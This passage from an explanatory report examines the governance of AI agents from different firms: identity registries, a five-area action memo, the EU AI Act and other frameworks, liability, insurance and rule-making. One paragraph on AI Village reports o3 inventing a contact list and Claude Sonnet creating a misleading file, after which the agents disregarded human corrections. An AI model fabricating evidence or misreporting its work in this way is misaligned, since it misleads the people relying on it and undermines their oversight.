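Even so, no member can reverse a completed deal or recall data from another firm without that firm's help. Different vendors' identity systems may also be incompatible, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

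### Open settings

People use OpenClaw agents to check in to flights and deal with customer service systems across the public web. A traveller can stop the agent, and the airline can refuse its requests. But neither has agreed to the other's rules for agents, and no register lists which agents are acceptable.

Reid and colleagues describe two ways for an organisation to operate an agent. It can restrict the agent to a few harmless actions and treat every stranger as a possible attacker. This approach suits narrow jobs, such as helping customers choose products, which an agent does for the Australian hardware chain Bunnings. Or the organisation can join others that voluntarily follow common standards, and have its agent deal only with agents that can prove they follow them. This allows more ambitious work, but the registers and reputation systems it needs are mostly immature.

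The largest gap is the lack of a widely trusted way to identify agents. Security researchers found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 agents each. When one person can register that many agents, any system that gives each agent one vote or counts agents' recommendations is easy to manipulate. Technical standards for proving identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check them. Credentials that expire quickly avoid this problem but work poorly for long-running agents.

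No one can stop a failure that spreads across many registries and marketplaces. Each operator could halt its own service, but it is unclear what legal protection it would have if it interrupted everyone's business to contain a fault that turned out to be minor.

Reid and colleagues offer their controls as options and don't rank them by effectiveness. Many of the controls for open settings depend on infrastructure that nobody has yet built at scale.

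### Five areas for action

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop on these gaps at a 2026 conference in Paris. The resulting memo, announced on 2 September, is Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. It sets out five areas for action:

- *Identify*: develop standard agent IDs, registries of models and other infrastructure for tracing actions to those responsible.
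- *Evaluate*: build tests of how agents behave with other systems, covering conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
- *Monitor*: watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed the agents work.
- *Report*: create ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- *Incentivise*: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

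The areas depend on one another. An insurer can't price a firm's risk without incident reports, and a report is of limited use if nobody can tell whose agent was involved. Identification is therefore a sensible place to start, though in open settings nobody has the standing to act on it. The workshop's 40 experts did not settle which actors are best placed to carry out each action, and this remains a question in Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the notice for a follow-up seminar on 10 September.

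AI Frontiers published similar proposals after another workshop, held in August 2026. They include agent IDs, "deployment cards" that report how agents behave after release, and limits on agents' access to financial systems, so that a rogue agent can't amass money.

### What law and standards require

Little AI law or guidance directly addresses interactions between agents from different organisations. The EU AI Act is binding, while the American and Asian frameworks below are voluntary.

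| Framework | Date and status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Duties began on 2 August 2025 | Developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 for most duties; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Automatic logs, human oversight and reports of serious incidents |
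| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched in February 2026; voluntary | Security, identity and compatibility of agents |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Launched in January 2026; voluntary | Limits on agents' access, human accountability, testing and monitoring |

The AI Act has no separate rules for agents. If a system counts as high-risk, its provider must design it to record events automatically and to let a person intervene or stop it. The firm that uses it must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The provider must also have a written agreement with suppliers of most components, setting out the information and technical access it needs from them. This duty doesn't cover other agents that the system deals with in a marketplace, because they are not components. The Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an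 AI system, but it gives an agent's operator no right to know what its agent is dealing with.

Developers of the most capable models can show they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, welcomed the code as the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions between agents. They expected European standards to replace it by 2027. The code applies to model developers, so it doesn't settle what two companies using those models owe each other.

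In the United States, NIST's request for information on agent security treats threats involving several agents as a separate area of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that NIST plans further reports along these lines. It also describes a research report by the Chinese standards committee TC260 that lists deadlock between conflicting agents and overloaded resources among the threats to multi-agent systems. Both threats resemble the failures in Anthropic's coding and job-queue experiments, but the TC260 report imposes no duties because it is only research.

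Singapore's framework, which Srinivasan (2026) calls the first government framework specifically for agentic systems, warns that coordination between agents can have unpredictable and cascading effects. Adoption is voluntary, but a customer can make the framework binding by writing it into a contract. For now, specific duties between firms whose agents interact come mainly from contracts, though general law on competition, data protection and fraud also applies.

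### An incident between two firms

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for several days. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

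Suppose the price is $18,000 and the supplier sets the hardware aside at once. Neither agent has departed from the instructions it received. An investigator could trace responsibility as follows:

1. *Join the records.* The buyer's log shows a limit of $20,000 on Monday, a correction on Tuesday and the purchase on Wednesday. The supplier's log shows the same purchase. If each firm has signed its log with a cryptographic key, it can't alter the log later without detection. The signature doesn't prove that the log was accurate in the first place.
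2. *Find the step that failed.* The correction never reached the running agent, because the agent's software didn't check the limit again before buying.
3. *Find who controlled that step.* The buyer set up the agent and its access system. The supplier had no way to see the new limit.
4. *Decide whether the deal stands.* Most US states have a law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. The supplier can also argue from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A business that withdraws an employee's authority may still be bound by the employee's deals with outsiders who reasonably believe the authority continues. Software isn't legally an agent in this sense, so a court could apply the rule only by analogy. The buyer would probably have to honour the purchase unless the marketplace's terms let it cancel.
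5. *Work out the loss.* If the buyer refuses to pay and the supplier resells the hardware for $15,000, the supplier has lost $3,000 plus any extra costs. The buyer may be able to recover this from its software vendor if the vendor promised that new limits would reach running agents.

A one-day cancellation period could have let the manager stop the deal if someone was watching for purchases above the new limit. Checking the limit again right before buying would have prevented the deal.

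None of this works unless the records are compatible. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published standard ways to record agents' actions, tool calls and decisions. Srinivasan describes these as the tracing infrastructure that liability analysis would require. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes tamper-evident logs that regulators or courts could inspect after an incident. Full logs may reveal customers' data or a firm's negotiating limits, so the agreement should also state who can open them and when.

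### When no single step caused the harm

A failure can't always be traced to one culprit, even with complete logs. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, asked to look the list up, created an empty file whose name suggested that the list existed. The agents treated the file as proof and spent four days searching for the list, despite people repeatedly telling them it didn't exist. The error began with o3, but Claude Sonnet's file made it convincing, and better records of where the file came from might have exposed the mistake.

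Sometimes harm occurs without any faulty step. Suppose five firms share a service that can handle 100,000 requests an hour, and the platform allows each firm 25,000. In one hour, every firm's agents use their full allowance. The total reaches 125,000, the service fails and the firms lose €50,000 between them. No firm's agents exceeded their limit, but any one firm could have prevented the failure by keeping its agents idle.

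A good agreement would make the platform responsible for the loss, although splitting it equally would be simpler. The platform set limits that added up to more than the service could handle, and only the platform could see the total. Being responsible for the loss would give it a reason to lower the limits or add capacity. If the firms had insisted on the higher limits after a warning, it would be fairer for them to share the loss.

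### Liability

Most harm involving AI agents has several possible defendants, including the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the firm that deployed it and the person who gave it a task. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers how far agency law can help decide which of them is liable. Under American agency law, a principal is liable for harm that an agent causes while acting within its authority, and for the principal's own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

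Copying agency law in full could backfire. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing often depends on how much control the principal had. If the same test applied to AI agents, firms could reduce their liability by supervising them less. Agency law also limits liability for negligence to foreseeable harm, so firms might not be liable for much of the harm an unpredictable AI agent causes.

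Kolt proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the purchasing example, the buyer is the answer to both questions. In other cases the answers may differ. A small shop might be the only one able to stop its agent during an incident, while the model's developer has far more money and better test results. A court could divide the loss between them, but neither would know its share in advance.

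This uncertainty is one argument for assigning responsibility beforehand. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* favoured rules such as *strict liability*, under which a party pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. Each party would answer for one part of building or running an agent, such as configuring the model, connecting the tools or deploying the agent, and could then install safeguards and estimate its costs. The weakness is that harm between agents may come from how the parts interact, as in the overloaded service, where all five firms' agents were working properly.

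A firm is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had relied on wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

Some scholars would let AI systems own property and be sued. That might help if an agent has outlived its principal or nobody can find the principal. But an agent with no assets couldn't pay, and a firm might use such an agent to avoid liability. And if agents had money of their own that they valued, Kolt points out, their interests could conflict with their principals'.

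The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm from defective products, including injury, damage to private property and destroyed personal data. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help the hardware supplier recover its $3,000. The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Claims between firms therefore still depend mostly on their contracts and on national law.

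### Insurance

Insurance can pay for losses that a small firm couldn't afford, and an insurer can demand precautions before offering cover. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires firms to log the full chain of agents' actions, according to Reid and colleagues. An insurer could charge lower premiums to firms that meet such a standard.

AI agents are difficult to insure because they may all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €100,000. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or €1 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If all the firms use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the average is still €1 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of losing €100 million at once. It would need far larger reserves, so it might charge more, cap its payments or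 refuse to cover firms that depend on the same model.

Some insurers are wary of covering AI, and since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI losses from general liability policies. A firm shouldn't assume that its existing policy covers its agents, and an agreement between firms should require proof of cover that names the agents.

### Central or overlapping rule-makers

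People who favour central rules can point out that voluntary groups can't compel outsiders to identify their agents, report incidents or stop a spreading failure, and that those with the most to hide are the least likely to join. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that agents on the open internet don't form a society without shared rules and a way to resolve disputes, and they look to platforms to supply both.

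A platform's interests may differ from those of its users. Lee and colleagues suggest that if agents trust one another's recommendations, a platform could display more agents' reviews to increase sales. This influence could also lead agents to buy things their principals don't need. A government regulator would have a wider mandate, but its authority usually ends at the border, and one badly chosen rule would affect everyone.

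Some people want several overlapping organisations to make rules for different activities. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus*, members of one industry and policy panel preferred voluntary, consensus-based standards to top-down regulation. Specialists can write rules for work they understand, and one organisation's failed experiment needn't harm the others. But firms may join whichever organisation has the weakest requirements. *Governing AI Agents*, from the Indian research centre CeRAI, proposes combining voluntary commitments with independent verification, which would at least make it harder for firms to claim to meet a standard when they don't.

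There are options between a single global regulator and no shared rules. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, which work together under a framework from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Voluntary standards can also spread, as happened with website security. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, gave websites free certificates that allow encrypted connections and show that a visitor has reached the right domain. No world government ordered websites to use them, but browsers began to warn visitors about sites without encryption.

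Banks, cloud providers and large platforms could put similar pressure on agents. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, describes six gates through which agents enter the human economy: law, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. The institution at each gate could admit only agents with certain verified properties. For example, a payment company might require a named principal and a spending limit. Donnat warns against designing each gate separately, because access to money is riskier for an agent that can also earn income and rent computers. Gatekeepers would also gain power over firms that can't operate without them, so a rejected firm needs a way to appeal.

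On balance, the case for a common authority is strongest for identity, incident reporting and emergency halts, because these fail if many agents are exempt. Rules about folders, delivery slots or test servers depend on local knowledge, so the people running each setting can usually write better ones than a common authority could.

### People outside the agreement

Rules often affect people outside the organisations that write them. Patients share corridors with hospital robots, and collusion between sellers' agents harms customers. Kolt argues that an agent that faithfully serves one user can still harm others, and compares this to the problem facing a trustee, who may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially. Asking everyone affected for consent would be impractical, since a popular system might affect millions.

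A rule-making body can give the people its rules affect some influence by publishing proposed rules and answering objections, reserving voting seats for consumers or workers, and responding to outside reports of harm. Seats alone may achieve little if two consumer representatives face 20 companies. For rules that affect safety or prices, a regulator with the power to reject proposals would offer stronger protection.

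Liability law also protects outsiders. Two companies that run delivery robots can agree to limit what they owe each other after a collision, but they generally can't limit what they owe an injured pedestrian who never signed the agreement. The pedestrian still has to find out whose robot was involved, so any identification system should let injured people, not just its members, learn who operates an agent.

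### Changing the rules

Rules that suit today's agents may not suit agents added later. Suppose nine firms share a test server under a first-come, first-served rule, and a new agent's job is to fix urgent security faults. It can't wait three days for a slot, but if the firms make an exception for urgent work and each can label its own work urgent, the rule will soon stop deciding who goes first.

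The voting method affects whether the firms can adapt. If each of the nine independently has a 90% chance of supporting a change, the change passes only 39% of the time when the vote must be unanimous, but 99% of the time when six votes are enough. Requiring unanimity protects a firm from changes that would ruin its work, but it also lets one firm block a repair that everyone else needs. The firms could use a six-vote majority for most changes and let any firm appeal to an arbiter if a change would leave it unable to do its job.

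*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) includes adaptation among seven principles for institutions that govern agents, alongside accountable authority and human direction. Törnberg also proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions and comparing the results. The nine firms could do this on a small scale by running copies of their agents under the old rule and the proposed one. They could then adopt the better rule for a trial period and let it lapse unless they renew it.

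Members won't have time to vote in an emergency, so the agreement should let one named person impose a restriction with a short time limit, and the members should review it afterwards. The members' decisions also have to reach agents that are already running, so each agent should check that it has the current rules before any important action. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistake of the purchasing agent that relied on an old spending limit.
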